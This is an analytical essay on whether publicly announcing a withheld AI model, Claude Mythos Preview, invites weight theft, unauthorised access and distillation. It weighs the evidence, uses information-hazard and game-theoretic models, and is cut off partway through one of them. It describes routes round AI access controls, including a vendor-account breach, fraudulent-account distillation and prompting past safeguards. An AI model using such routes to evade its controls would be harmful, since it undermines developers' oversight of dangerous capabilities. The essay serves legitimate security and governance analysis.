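# Announcing an AI model as too powerful to release: does it invite theft and attempts at access?

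## What is withheld, what is announced, and how a model can be taken

Companies that train large AI models normally sell access to them. A few times, a company has instead announced a new model while declining to release it because of the damage people could do with it. OpenAI did this in 2019 with the full version of GPT-2, a text generator. The best-known recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Critics say such announcements alert thieves, spies and hobbyists to a valuable target, and that a company with a dangerous model would do better to keep quiet about it.

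Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced Claude Mythos Preview, described a general-purpose language model that had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. Eleven outside partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also had access. A technical post published the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), compared the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Opus turned the flaws into working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a system) twice in several hundred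 attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had also asked Mythos Preview to produce an exploit overnight and found a complete one in the morning. Anyone who read both texts could learn that the model existed, who was using it and roughly how valuable it would be to a thief.

### Weights, servers and copies

When a company withholds a model, it holds back a file containing the model's weights, the very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its maker. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, treats having the weights as equivalent to having trained the model, without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars that training costs. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), on the US government's readiness for AI-related threats, says more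 cautiously that this is true in some cases but not all. That caution seems right, because running a model of this class takes a lot of specialised hardware, which a state can obtain but most hobbyists cannot.

Under hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the company or its cloud partners run, and customers send requests over the internet and get answers back. Restricted access works the same way, except that only organisations the company has approved may use the model. The Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview this way, through Anthropic's own interface and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some fifty organisations could therefore use the model without receiving copies of it, but their access greatly increased the number of accounts, employees and contractors through which an outsider might reach it.

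The most serious way for an outsider to get a closed model is to steal its weights, which the research institute RAND describes as the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that a thief could then strip out the safeguards and distribute an unconstrained version at scale. The company could not stop this, because it would have no account to close and the copy's use would not show up on its servers. *Certified Safe* notes that thieves can take a model that nobody is using yet, so keeping quiet about a model does not rule out theft. It also notes, citing RAND, that even heavy spending on security may not keep out the best-resourced states.

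Unauthorised access gives an intruder less than stealing the weights would. The intruder uses the hosted model without approval, for example through a stolen password or a contractor's account, and gets whatever the account allows until the company notices. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* mentions a breach of this kind in April 2026, in which a group reached Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. The company keeps the weights, can inspect its logs and can close the account. If necessary, it can cut off all customers, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after the US government barred foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic restored general service only at the start of July, and Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, includes the episode in the models' "checkered history". But a company cannot take back answers the model has already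 given, so an exploit the model wrote for an intruder still works after the account is closed.

The remaining route is distillation, which means training another model on the target's answers so that it picks up some of the target's abilities. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model yields powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Distillation requires a large number of exchanges with the target. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. The company can ban such accounts, but the resellers behind them open new ones. A finished copy is as far beyond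 the company's control as a stolen model file, though it probably matches the original less closely. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists related techniques, in which the attacker tries to reconstruct a model from the raw numerical scores behind its answers or from physical traces of its computation. Where access is restricted, distillation has to start with either unauthorised access or abuse by an approved user.

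### Two decisions, four policies

A company with a finished and dangerous model can handle it in roughly four ways.

| Policy | Who can use the model | Who knows what it can do |
|---|---|---|
| General release | Anyone, usually through hosted access with safeguards | Everyone |
| Announced withholding | The company, and perhaps approved organisations | Everyone |
| Quiet withholding | The company | The company's own staff |
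| Private notice | The company and selected defenders | Those defenders, and the governments it briefs |

Use and knowledge have separate columns because they are separate decisions, and Anthropic gave separate reasons for them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long safety document that accompanied Mythos Preview, gives the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws as the reason for withholding it, since that skill serves attackers as well as defenders. The company's own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the decision. Anthropic published the card because it thought it important to document the model and learn from it while preparing the next generation. It had never before published a system card for a model that it was not putting on general sale. Carlini and colleagues add a further motive, since their post ends with advice to defenders and a call for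 the whole industry to act urgently. Anthropic could have withheld the model without announcing it, by giving it to the same partners under a confidentiality agreement and publishing nothing for as long as the secret held.

Just Security reports that European governments have asked why a private American company should decide who gets to defend themselves with Mythos. That complaint is about withholding the model, while the worry about theft is about announcing it.

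Announcements also differ in how much they reveal. Anthropic publicized what Mythos Preview could do but withheld nearly all the flaws the model had found, because more than 99% of them were still unrepaired. For some, it published only cryptographic fingerprints, strings of characters that reveal nothing about the flaws now but will let Anthropic prove later what it knew in April. Would-be attackers learned from the announcement that the model existed, but very little about which flaws they could exploit without it.

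Anthropic applied all four policies to the Mythos models in less than four months. It opened an early version to its own staff on 24 February 2026 and said nothing in public, which is quiet withholding or close to it (the model was not yet final). Partners then used the model for several weeks before the announcement, and the company discussed its offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, which is private notice. Draft blog posts leaked on 26 March and revealed the model's name. Announced withholding began on 7 April. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a general release on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, stayed with a small group of defenders. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on the speed of the release, which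 came less than three months after the company judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

That split is still in place in December 2026. Anthropic released the current pair on 9 November, making Fable 5.2 available to all users and opening Mythos 5.2 to applications from organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). When safeguards flag a Fable user's request as risky, an older, less capable model often answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Mythos users must go through one of two verification programmes, and under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps their data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

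Anthropic now sells access to the model but withholds its use with the safeguards lifted. This changes the options of some attackers more than others. A person who wants to try the most capable Claude can subscribe. A person who wants its hacking skills can apply for access, steal an approved user's access, or try to get around Fable's safeguards through prompting. That last route did not exist when the only Mythos-class model was unavailable to the public. For a spy seeking the weights, the distinction between Fable and Mythos hardly matters, because both use the same underlying model.

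### The claim, link by link

"Announcing a dangerous model invites theft" sounds like one claim. It is a chain, and it holds only if each of these is true:

1. The announcement tells attackers something they did not already know.
2. Because of it, they make more attempts or put more effort into them.
3. More attempts succeed as a result.
4. The successes do harm that would not have happened otherwise.

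How much an announcement reveals depends on what its audience already knew. A month before the Mythos post, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so a criminal who relied on public statements learned a lot on 7 April. A foreign intelligence service that was already watching the company may have learned almost nothing. Private messages, court papers or intelligence findings would be good evidence on this point if they showed when an attacker first took an interest and what prompted it.

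In principle, one could measure a rise in attempts by counting attempts on the same company before and after the announcement, then comparing the change with the same weeks at a rival or with the weeks after an ordinary product launch. According to Anthropic's account of distillation, when the company released a new model during a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This suggests that at least one taker follows Anthropic's releases very closely. But a release brings news and access together, so the episode doesn't show what MiniMax would have done on hearing of a model it could not reach. The effort behind attempts is harder to measure than their number, and it may matter more, because one patient team working for a state is a greater danger to the weights than a thousand people guessing passwords.

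More attempts need not mean more successes. If an announcement doubles the number of attempts, but the company has anticipated this and halved each attempt's chance of success, the expected number of successes stays the same. In the Mythos case, the effect of publicity is also easy to confuse with the effect of sharing access, because Anthropic confirmed on the day it announced the model that about fifty organisations were using it. If an outsider gets in through one of those organisations or a supplier, the cause may be the sharing of access and have little to do with the publicity. In that case, a company that shared the model privately with the same partners would have run much the same risk. Anthropic appears to take the danger from partners seriously. When it added about 150 organisations in June, it required each to meet its security requirements before getting access, according to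 Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Separating the two causes would require knowing how the intruders got in and whether they would have known to try without the announcement.

A group can break in and play with the model without hurting anyone much. The relevant harm is attacks that investigators can trace to the stolen model or the borrowed access, and these count in full only if the attackers had no other route to a comparable ability, such as a rival's model or a distilled copy. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months. Just Security had already written that restricting release "only buys time". If they are right, an early theft mostly brings forward a danger that was coming anyway. That can still be serious, because defenders lose months they hoped to use to repair their software.

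### What a count of attacks measures

Even a well-documented rise in attacks could mislead, because detected attempts, successes and news reports are different things. The number of detected attempts depends on how hard the company looks, so a company that tightens its monitoring just before an announcement will find more attempts the following week even if attackers have not changed their behaviour. Successful thefts tend to be undercounted, because the more skilful ones are less likely to be noticed and copying a file leaves the original in place. News reports cover only some of the attempts and successes, selected by journalists, by companies with reasons to speak or stay silent, and sometimes by intruders who boast.

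The public record over-represents attempts on famous models. For example, if outsiders made ten attempts on a famous model and ten on an obscure one, and reporters learned of half of the first set and a tenth of the second, the record would show five attempts on the famous model and one on the other. Fame would seem to have made the model five times as likely to be targeted, although it had only increased the coverage.

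The problem is worse when a company withholds a model without announcing it. Journalists cannot report a break-in if nobody outside the company knows the model exists, and the company has strong reasons not to disclose one. Testing the critics' claim requires comparing attempts on announced and unannounced models, but the public record contains almost no attempts on unannounced ones. This could be because few people try or because their attempts do not become public.

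## The argument that publicity makes a company a target

Few attacks are on record, so the critics' case rests mostly on reasoning about what attackers want and already know. After outsiders got into Mythos in April, Hart (2026) wrote in The Verge article *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating* that Anthropic had made the model "an obvious target" by hyping it as too dangerous for the public. Hart meant a target for both malicious actors and hackers who simply want a challenge.

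According to this argument, people who might break into an AI company have more possible targets than time, so they choose partly by what they believe each target is worth. A company that announces a model and calls it too dangerous to sell directs them to one target and tells them it is valuable. Refusing to sell the model also removes the legal way to get access, so anyone who wants it must break in or go without. As a result, more people try to break in, or the same people try harder.

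Few would dispute that attackers choose targets based on what they believe about them. But it is unclear how much the announcement adds to the risk, because the attackers who could do the most damage may already have known about the model, and it would be worth stealing even if nobody had announced it.

Casey Newton appears to make the same complaint as Hart, but on a close reading does not. Newton's column on the day of the announcement, Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, contains the line that the incentives to steal Anthropic's weights "just went up significantly". The line comes in a passage about what Newton calls the uncomfortable premise of Project Glasswing, that the only protection against dangerous models is to build them first. Building them concentrates power in one company and concentrates risk there too, and theft is Newton's example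 of the risk. So Newton blames the capability and the fact that a single company holds it. The column nowhere suggests that Anthropic should have kept quiet. (It also discloses that Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic.)

If Newton is right, silence would leave the model just as valuable and hide it only from people who hadn't already found out about it. The column also quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper on a second target for thieves. Piper said Anthropic now had zero-day exploits for almost every software project people have heard of. Such exploits use flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. A thief who copied them would not need the model's weights or the hardware to run it. The exploits would lose value as makers repaired their software, though, while a stolen model could keep finding new flaws.

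### What an announcement gives away

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) provides terms for this kind of worry. It defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, and sometimes just from showing that something can be done, as with the first nuclear bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to an especially potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already public.

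Bostrom argues that attention matters because an adversary has countless ways to do harm and must search for the best ones. If defenders talk mostly about viral weapons, they suggest to an adversary that viruses are promising. Bostrom was writing about choosing a method, but the same reasoning applies to a thief of AI models choosing a target. Newton's point is closer to what Bostrom calls a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which having some information makes its holder a target. A company with a model like Mythos faces this hazard as soon as anyone hostile learns or guesses that it has one.

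Attackers can learn three different things from an announcement like the one in April, and each affects theft differently.

Outsiders can learn from an announcement that the capability is possible. This mainly encourages people to build their own version, since a laboratory will invest in a capability it knows is achievable. In the Mythos case, the news probably had little effect even on that. As Newton noted, the model's hacking skill came from the same general improvements that every other leading laboratory was pursuing, so rivals could reach it by continuing their existing work.

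Thieves can also learn from the announcement that a particular company has the capability. They need to know this, but they would learn it from any product launch too.

Finally, they can learn that the model is worth a great deal, and this is where a refusal to release it adds the most. Companies often call their new products powerful, but the claim is easier to believe when a company gives up revenue, at least for a while, by declining to sell the product. A reader who saw figures on how far Mythos Preview outdid its predecessor at writing exploits could also roughly estimate how much effort a theft would justify. Anthropic could have announced the model without these figures, but software makers would then have had less reason to take the warning seriously.

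Bostrom also offers some support for the other side. "Secrets have a special allure," Bostrom writes, and someone who catches an enemy hiding an idea may conclude that it is worth having. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. This objection applies to announced withholding, since the company tells everyone that there is something they may not have. It also applies to quiet withholding once an outsider finds out. Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious any of these hazards is, so the paper can't settle which policy is worse.

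### Who learns something new

The main reply to the critics is that capable spies already watch the leading AI companies, so amateurs learn far more from publicity than states do. The strength of this reply depends on the attacker.

The critics' argument is strongest for hobbyists, who can't run stolen weights and mostly want to try something new. Hart relays Bloomberg's reporting that the group that got into Mythos wanted to play with it and avoided hacking tasks, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. They could have subscribed if the model had been on sale, so this kind of intrusion results from both the publicity and the refusal to release. Even so, some hobbyists go looking without an announcement to prompt them. Fortune (2026) described the group as "info-seekers" who used bots to scour the web. The harm in such cases is usually small, but Pia Hüsch, a research fellow at the Royal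 United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Hart that the episode showed how many people could do the same without sophisticated means. Hart added that others might be less restrained.

Criminals want working exploits that can't be traced to them. They probably learned more from the announcement than anyone else, but a hosted model is awkward for them because the company can log what its users do. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook and Yahoo, told Newton in April that open-weight models, which anyone can download, would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. Every ransomware gang could then find and exploit bugs without leaving traces for the police. A gang that expected this had good reason to wait instead of attacking Anthropic. This is only a guess, but publicity may have done more to interest criminals in AI hacking generally than in stealing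 this one model.

Rival companies follow one another's results closely, and most respond to a better model by trying to train one of their own. MiniMax, one of the Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, had already shown that it could switch to a new model within a day of its release, so it had little need of an announcement to alert it. But distilling a model requires accounts with access to it, and Anthropic wasn't selling any for Mythos Preview. Withholding the model therefore probably reduced the risk of distillation more than announcing it increased that risk.

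Anthropic's employees already knew the model existed, since staff had been using an early version since February. But publicity can increase demand from outside, which makes it easier for an insider with something to sell to find a buyer. The announcement also named eleven outside partners, which gave foreign intelligence services a list of places to start looking for people to recruit or deceive. Anthropic could have left out the names without weakening its warning about software much.

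The reply is strongest when the attacker is a state. David Lindner of the security company Contrast Security told Fortune (2026) that if some random Discord forum had got access to Mythos, "it's already been breached by China". Lindner offered no direct evidence, and his inference has a gap because the hobbyists reached a hosted service. Their access shows something about how Anthropic controlled accounts but very little about how it guarded the weights. If Lindner was right, though, China did not need the announcement, and the critics' argument fails for the attacker they have most reason to fear.

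This argument has a limit, because people within a state know different things. The analysts who watch AI companies may have known about Mythos in March while the officials who set their budgets did not, and a public claim about flaws in every major operating system is easy to show to a minister. Some states had no analysts on the subject. Publicity could lead both kinds of government to try harder, but how much harder is unknown.

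These cases suggest that the critics should worry more about smaller states and rich criminal groups than about hobbyists or China, because these groups can do real damage but are not well enough informed to have known about the model before it was announced. Hüsch told Hart that some of those who would want a model like this are very well funded.

### Was Mythos oversold?

Other critics said the danger was largely advertising. Fortune reported that Sam Altman, the week the break-in became public, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Altman runs OpenAI, a direct competitor that had withheld GPT-2 in 2019. In October 2025, before Mythos, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House AI czar, had accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators. Sacks was complaining about state AI laws,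 so his remark is evidence of a long-running quarrel and has no bearing on what Mythos could do.

Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, summarized the practice as "Scare, hype, release" and traced it to the GPT-2 announcement, whose authors included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later of Anthropic. The general release in June is equally consistent with this pattern and with a company that meant its warning and spent two months building safeguards. Mike Masnick (2026) took a middle view on the technology blog Techdirt, having heard from people in the industry that the tool was good and useful but "not magical".

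A company can profit from an accurate warning, so arguments about motive can't settle whether the claims were true. Tests are better evidence, and the best early one came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model solved 73% of its expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also ran it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had a way in, and could not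 say how it would do against good defences.

The most widely discussed evidence on the other side came from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took bugs that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small or cheap models. All eight models spotted the bug in FreeBSD, an operating system, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (words or parts of words). Only one model recovered the whole chain of reasoning for a subtler, 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, another operating system.

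A flaw is much easier to find in a passage of code that someone has already picked out than in a whole operating system. Fort said the experiment did not show that open models could discover and exploit the FreeBSD flaw on their own. A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported the flaw after the code had been repaired. Fort reran the test on both the flawed and the repaired code, and only one model was right every time. Most invented reasons why the repaired code was still dangerous, so the fact that they flagged the real flaw does not show that they could tell flawed code from safe code.

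*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from Semgrep, another code-security company, tested five other models with most of that help removed. Researchers gave them the whole file containing each bug and asked them to find the vulnerability, eight times per model. None gave a fully correct answer for either bug. GPT-5.4 came closest on FreeBSD, naming the right function and part of the mechanism in two of its eight tries. The models did much better when given only the faulty function, which suggests that knowing where to look explains much of AISLE's result.

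AISLE replied with a simple program that ran cheap models over the complete kernels (the core code) of FreeBSD and OpenBSD, with no passages selected in advance. Fort reported in *System Over Model* that it found the FreeBSD bug. Vidoc Security also used two public models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, with a routine that split the code into chunks, and argued from the results that the abilities Anthropic had advertised were already available to anyone. These replies narrow the gap with Mythos in finding flaws, but they are much weaker evidence that cheap models could turn flaws into working attacks. In Fort's first experiment, the models discussed how one might exploit the FreeBSD bug, but none proposed splitting the attack across 15 separate requests, as Mythos had, and nobody ran the attacks they did propose.

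Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and drew the same distinction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit-building, into one index. Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had reported that the two models were about equal. Epoch AI attributed this partly to tests on an early version of Mythos and partly to older tests on which both models already scored near the maximum. The version that Anthropic gave its partners also completed, in three of ten attempts, a second AISI simulation that Mythos had failed in the original evaluation.

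Cloudflare, one of the Glasswing partners, similarly said that earlier models would find an interesting bug, explain why it mattered and stop, while Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious exploit.

Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos's ability to find flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had also put up to $100 million of credits into the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs for the same money. On curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than previous tools. In August, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked it 15th of 17 by the share it found of one class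 of known website flaws, which let a user reach other people's records. The comparison was uneven because Mythos ran in a product set up to look for many kinds of flaw and Semgrep graded its answers by a different method.

So the charge of hype is mostly wrong about the model's ability to build exploits, but somewhat justified about its ability to find bugs. It would be fair to call the announcement overstated in places, but not a marketing stunt.

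### What exaggeration does to the risk of theft

Thieves act on what they believe a model is worth, so an inflated claim can attract as many attempts as a true one, at least until they learn better. The truth matters later, when an attacker has the model and tries to use it. If a company exaggerates, it takes on the extra attacks that come with a famous target, and its defenders spend their time on them, even though the stolen model would do little harm. An intruder drawn by an empty boast may also find something else worth taking on the way in, such as customer data or another model. (Bostrom's paper leaves false information aside, so an exaggerated announcement is not strictly an attention hazard in the original sense, though it can work in the same way.)

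This makes it hard to press both complaints against Anthropic at full strength. If small public models can do most of what Mythos does, a thief gains little by stealing it. The announcement could have drawn thieves to something dangerous only if Mythos was well ahead of what criminals could already get. A critic can consistently say that hype drew pointless attacks, but that complaint is about nuisance and cost, and is much milder than Hart's.

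The sceptics may have reduced the danger, because an attacker who believed AISLE would have seen less reason to take risks to get Mythos. AISI's results gave attackers more reason, because a government laboratory with nothing to sell had confirmed that the model was unusually good at attacking networks. That is more persuasive than anything Anthropic could publish about itself. An intelligence service with its own specialists would read both AISLE's and AISI's findings and could judge the value of the weights fairly well, whatever the tone of the announcement. Hobbyists are more likely to go by the headlines, so exaggeration probably affects them most.

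## What formal models say about attackers' incentives and delay

A company deciding whether to announce a dangerous AI model needs to know how much harder thieves will try to steal it because of the publicity, and whether the warning helps defenders enough to make up for that. Both are hard to measure. Mathematical models can't replace those measurements, but they can show how large one effect would have to be to outweigh the other.

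### Whom withholding delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) starts from the idea that withholding a model delays only those who can't get a comparable capability another way. A foreign state may be able to steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through a reseller or use a foreign company's model. Defenders with little money often lack these options. If attackers find a substitute sooner than defenders do, withholding can delay defenders more than attackers.

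In Commey's model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time, at constant rates of λ_S and λ_D per year. Because the rates are constant, a group's chance of success next week is the same however long it has been trying, and its average wait is one year divided by its rate. Commey's starting values are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Commey chose these values to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data. Each rate is the sum of the rates for separate routes, so λ_S includes theft, distillation, independent development and any other route to the capability.

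Commey then adds up the time each group has the capability, giving less weight to later years (the discount rate, ρ, is 0.35 a year). A group with access from the first day would score the maximum. Under restriction, a group scores a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of that maximum, which is 73% for adversaries and 67% for defenders at the starting values. The fraction rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries an access advantage exactly when λ_S exceeds λ_D. This advantage is an average, and defenders may still gain access first in any single case.

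This doesn't mean the company should release the model. Withholding it denies nearly all of the capability to opportunistic attackers, who would use a dangerous model if it were cheap and easy to get but have almost no other way to get one. Published weights also can't be recalled. Commey compares controlled access, a defender-first window (a period in which selected defenders have the model before the public does), publication of the weights with safeguards, and publication with hardly any. In 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publication with safeguards came out best in 44%, the defender-first window in 31%, controlled access in 18% and nearly unrestricted publication in 7%. But these shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions. Controlled access came out best 8% of the time with narrow ranges and 32% with wide ones, so the results are weak evidence about which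 policy is best in practice.

Commey also considers an adversary that already has a substitute. Withholding a model does not reduce that adversary's abilities, though it may still stop others. China would be in this position if David Lindner was right that it had already breached Mythos. Withholding the model from defenders would then have left them worse off without weakening China.

### How hard attackers try

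The model also covers how much effort each group puts into getting a substitute, which is where publicity could matter. An attacker's rate is λ₀ + k × E, where λ₀ is the rate without any effort, E is effort and k is how much each unit of effort adds. Effort costs c × E²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. If v is the value of access to the attacker, the best level of effort is the one that satisfies

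c × E = v × k / (λ₀ + k × E + ρ)²

The left side is the cost of trying slightly harder, and the right side is the benefit. When v rises, the benefit exceeds the cost at the old level of effort, so the attacker tries harder until the two are equal again. Attackers who value access more therefore get it sooner, on average.

Commey does not model announcements. The four policies differ in who can use the AI model, while what attackers know about it stays the same. But attackers act on the value they perceive, so one can extend Commey's model by treating an announcement as a rise in v. That extension is not in the paper, and neither are the numbers in the rest of this discussion of effort or in the worked example after it.

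Suppose an attacker has no chance of success without effort (λ₀ = 0) and starts at Commey's rate of 0.95. If an announcement doubled the perceived value of access, then under the equation the rate would rise by only about a third, to 1.25. The perceived value would have to nearly triple to raise the rate by half. The response is weak because each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, and because an attacker who expects to succeed soon anyway gains little by hurrying. The company could cancel the effect of the near-tripling by improving its defences enough that each unit of effort achieved about 40% less.

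These figures depend on the cost curve Commey assumed, and they describe an attacker who was already trying. For a smaller state or a rich criminal group that had never heard of the model, the perceived value before the announcement was close to zero, so the proportional increase could be very large. These groups' attempts would also add to the existing ones, since the rates of independent attackers add up. The equation is therefore somewhat reassuring about a well-informed intelligence service, but much less so about newcomers.

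The equation may also overstate attackers' effort because Commey derives it for a model that stays restricted indefinitely. If attackers expect a general release in six months, stealing the model gives them at most a six-month head start, and many will prefer to wait. Announcing a release date along with the model might therefore reduce the incentive to steal it. This would work better on criminals who want to use the model than on a state that wants the weights, since a hosted release with safeguards doesn't provide the weights.

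### A six-month race

For a defender-first window to do its job, the selected defenders must put protection in place before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ per year and the window lasts τ years, Commey's formula for the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversary's rate and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The first part is the chance that defenders would beat the adversary if there were no deadline. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the deadline.

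A long window does not guarantee success. In one of Commey's examples, defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5 and the adversary finds substitutes at a rate of 4. A one-year window then succeeds only 11% of the time, and an unlimited window would barely raise that figure.

This example uses illustrative numbers and a window of half a year. If the company keeps quiet, the adversary's rate is Commey's 0.95 and defenders deploy at a rate of 2, or after six months on average. If the company announces the model, the adversary's rate rises by half, to 1.425, but defenders take the danger more seriously and deploy twice as fast, after three months on average.

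| Illustrative case | λ | μ | Defenders first | Adversary first | Neither in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.95 | 2 | 52% | 25% | 23% |
| Announced, with faster defenders | 1.425 | 4 | 69% | 25% | 7% |
| Quiet, with equally fast defenders | 0.95 | 4 | 74% | 18% | 8% |

With these numbers, announcing raises the defenders' chance of finishing first from about 52% to about 69%. The adversary's chance hardly changes, because announcing speeds up both sides and the effects roughly cancel out. Almost all the gain comes from cases in which the defenders would still have been working when the window closed if the company had stayed quiet.

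To cancel the gain, the adversary's rate, λ, would have to reach about 3.5, or about 3.65 times the quiet rate. In the effort equation, perceived value would have to rise more than thirtyfold to produce that increase. λ also covers every route to a substitute, while an announcement mainly affects theft. If theft made up a fifth of the quiet rate, it would have to become about fourteen times as fast to bring the total to 3.5. Even the 50% increase in the example would require theft to become three and a half times as fast.

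Much of this advantage comes from the short window. With only six months, slow defenders run out of time almost as often as the adversary beats them, so a small increase in speed helps them a lot. Defenders who deployed 16% faster would make up for an adversary who had become 50% faster, whereas with no time limit they would need to be 50% faster too.

But this result depends on the assumption that publicity speeds up defenders. If defenders deploy at a rate of 4 either way, silence does better, 74% to 69%, because the announcement then helps only the adversary. The critics are right in that case, although the difference of five percentage points is smaller than the gain from getting defenders to move faster.

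The main question is therefore whether publicity speeds up defenders. It may not do so for the partners in a programme like Project Glasswing, because they have the model and have seen what it can do, so a public post tells them little. But a security team may find it easier to get money and staff when its board has read about the danger in the news, and publicity lets the team discuss the problem openly with suppliers. Publicity may matter most after a partner has written a patch, since the patch protects only the people who install it and most of them are outside the programme.

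### When a warning helps defenders

A model from computer security law helps to separate these cases. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tried to reconcile the computer security experts' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the Second World War slogan that loose lips sink ships. He argued that disclosure has one effect on attackers and another on defenders, and that either can be large or small.

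When disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, openness is best, as advocates of open-source software argue. When it mostly helps attackers, secrecy is best, as in the military. When it helps both a lot, Swire calls the case information sharing, and the problem is to inform defenders without informing attackers. When it helps neither much, the information may as well be in the public domain.

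Swire argues that defenders gain most from disclosure when many third parties use the system, when there is no good way to inform only friendly defenders, and when nobody has the authority to make them put defences in place. These conditions describe the world's software well. Anthropic could brief fifty organisations in private, but it could not privately warn everyone who would need to install those organisations' repairs, or make them do so.

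Anthropic's position in defending the model's weights is much closer to the military case. It knows who guards its servers and can give them orders, so it doesn't need a public announcement to improve its own security. The same announcement can therefore make software more secure and the model less secure. Swire's scheme does not settle which effect is larger, but it suggests that a company should separate the information as far as possible, telling the public what it needs to know to prepare and leaving out anything that would mainly help a thief.

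Swire also argues that a hidden trap may work very well against the first intruder, but that secrecy is much less useful when attackers can probe a system many times with little effort and learn from each failure. Silence about a model has a similar weakness, because it works only until one leak or one well-placed source gives the secret away. After that, the company must rely on its other defences. The draft posts that leaked in March ended any secrecy about Mythos's name twelve days before Anthropic had planned to speak.

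### Why equal access can favour attackers

Commey treats the defenders' speed as a single number. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) examine what determines that speed and ask why defenders need a head start at all if both sides will eventually have the same model.

In the game, a company first commits to a release policy, and then a defender and an adversary race to deal with the same software flaws. The company can release the model to both at once, give it to the defender some weeks before the adversary, or keep it from both (an embargo). It cares about the damage to the defender and the cost of delaying the release. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first, anticipating how the others will respond.

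The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the adversary only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. The adversary can also study a shipped patch to find the flaw it repairs, then attack users who haven't installed it. In the model, each step has a certain chance of success in each one-week round. Landolt and colleagues took the speed of installation from industry data, which put the average time to repair at about 63 days, or nine rounds.

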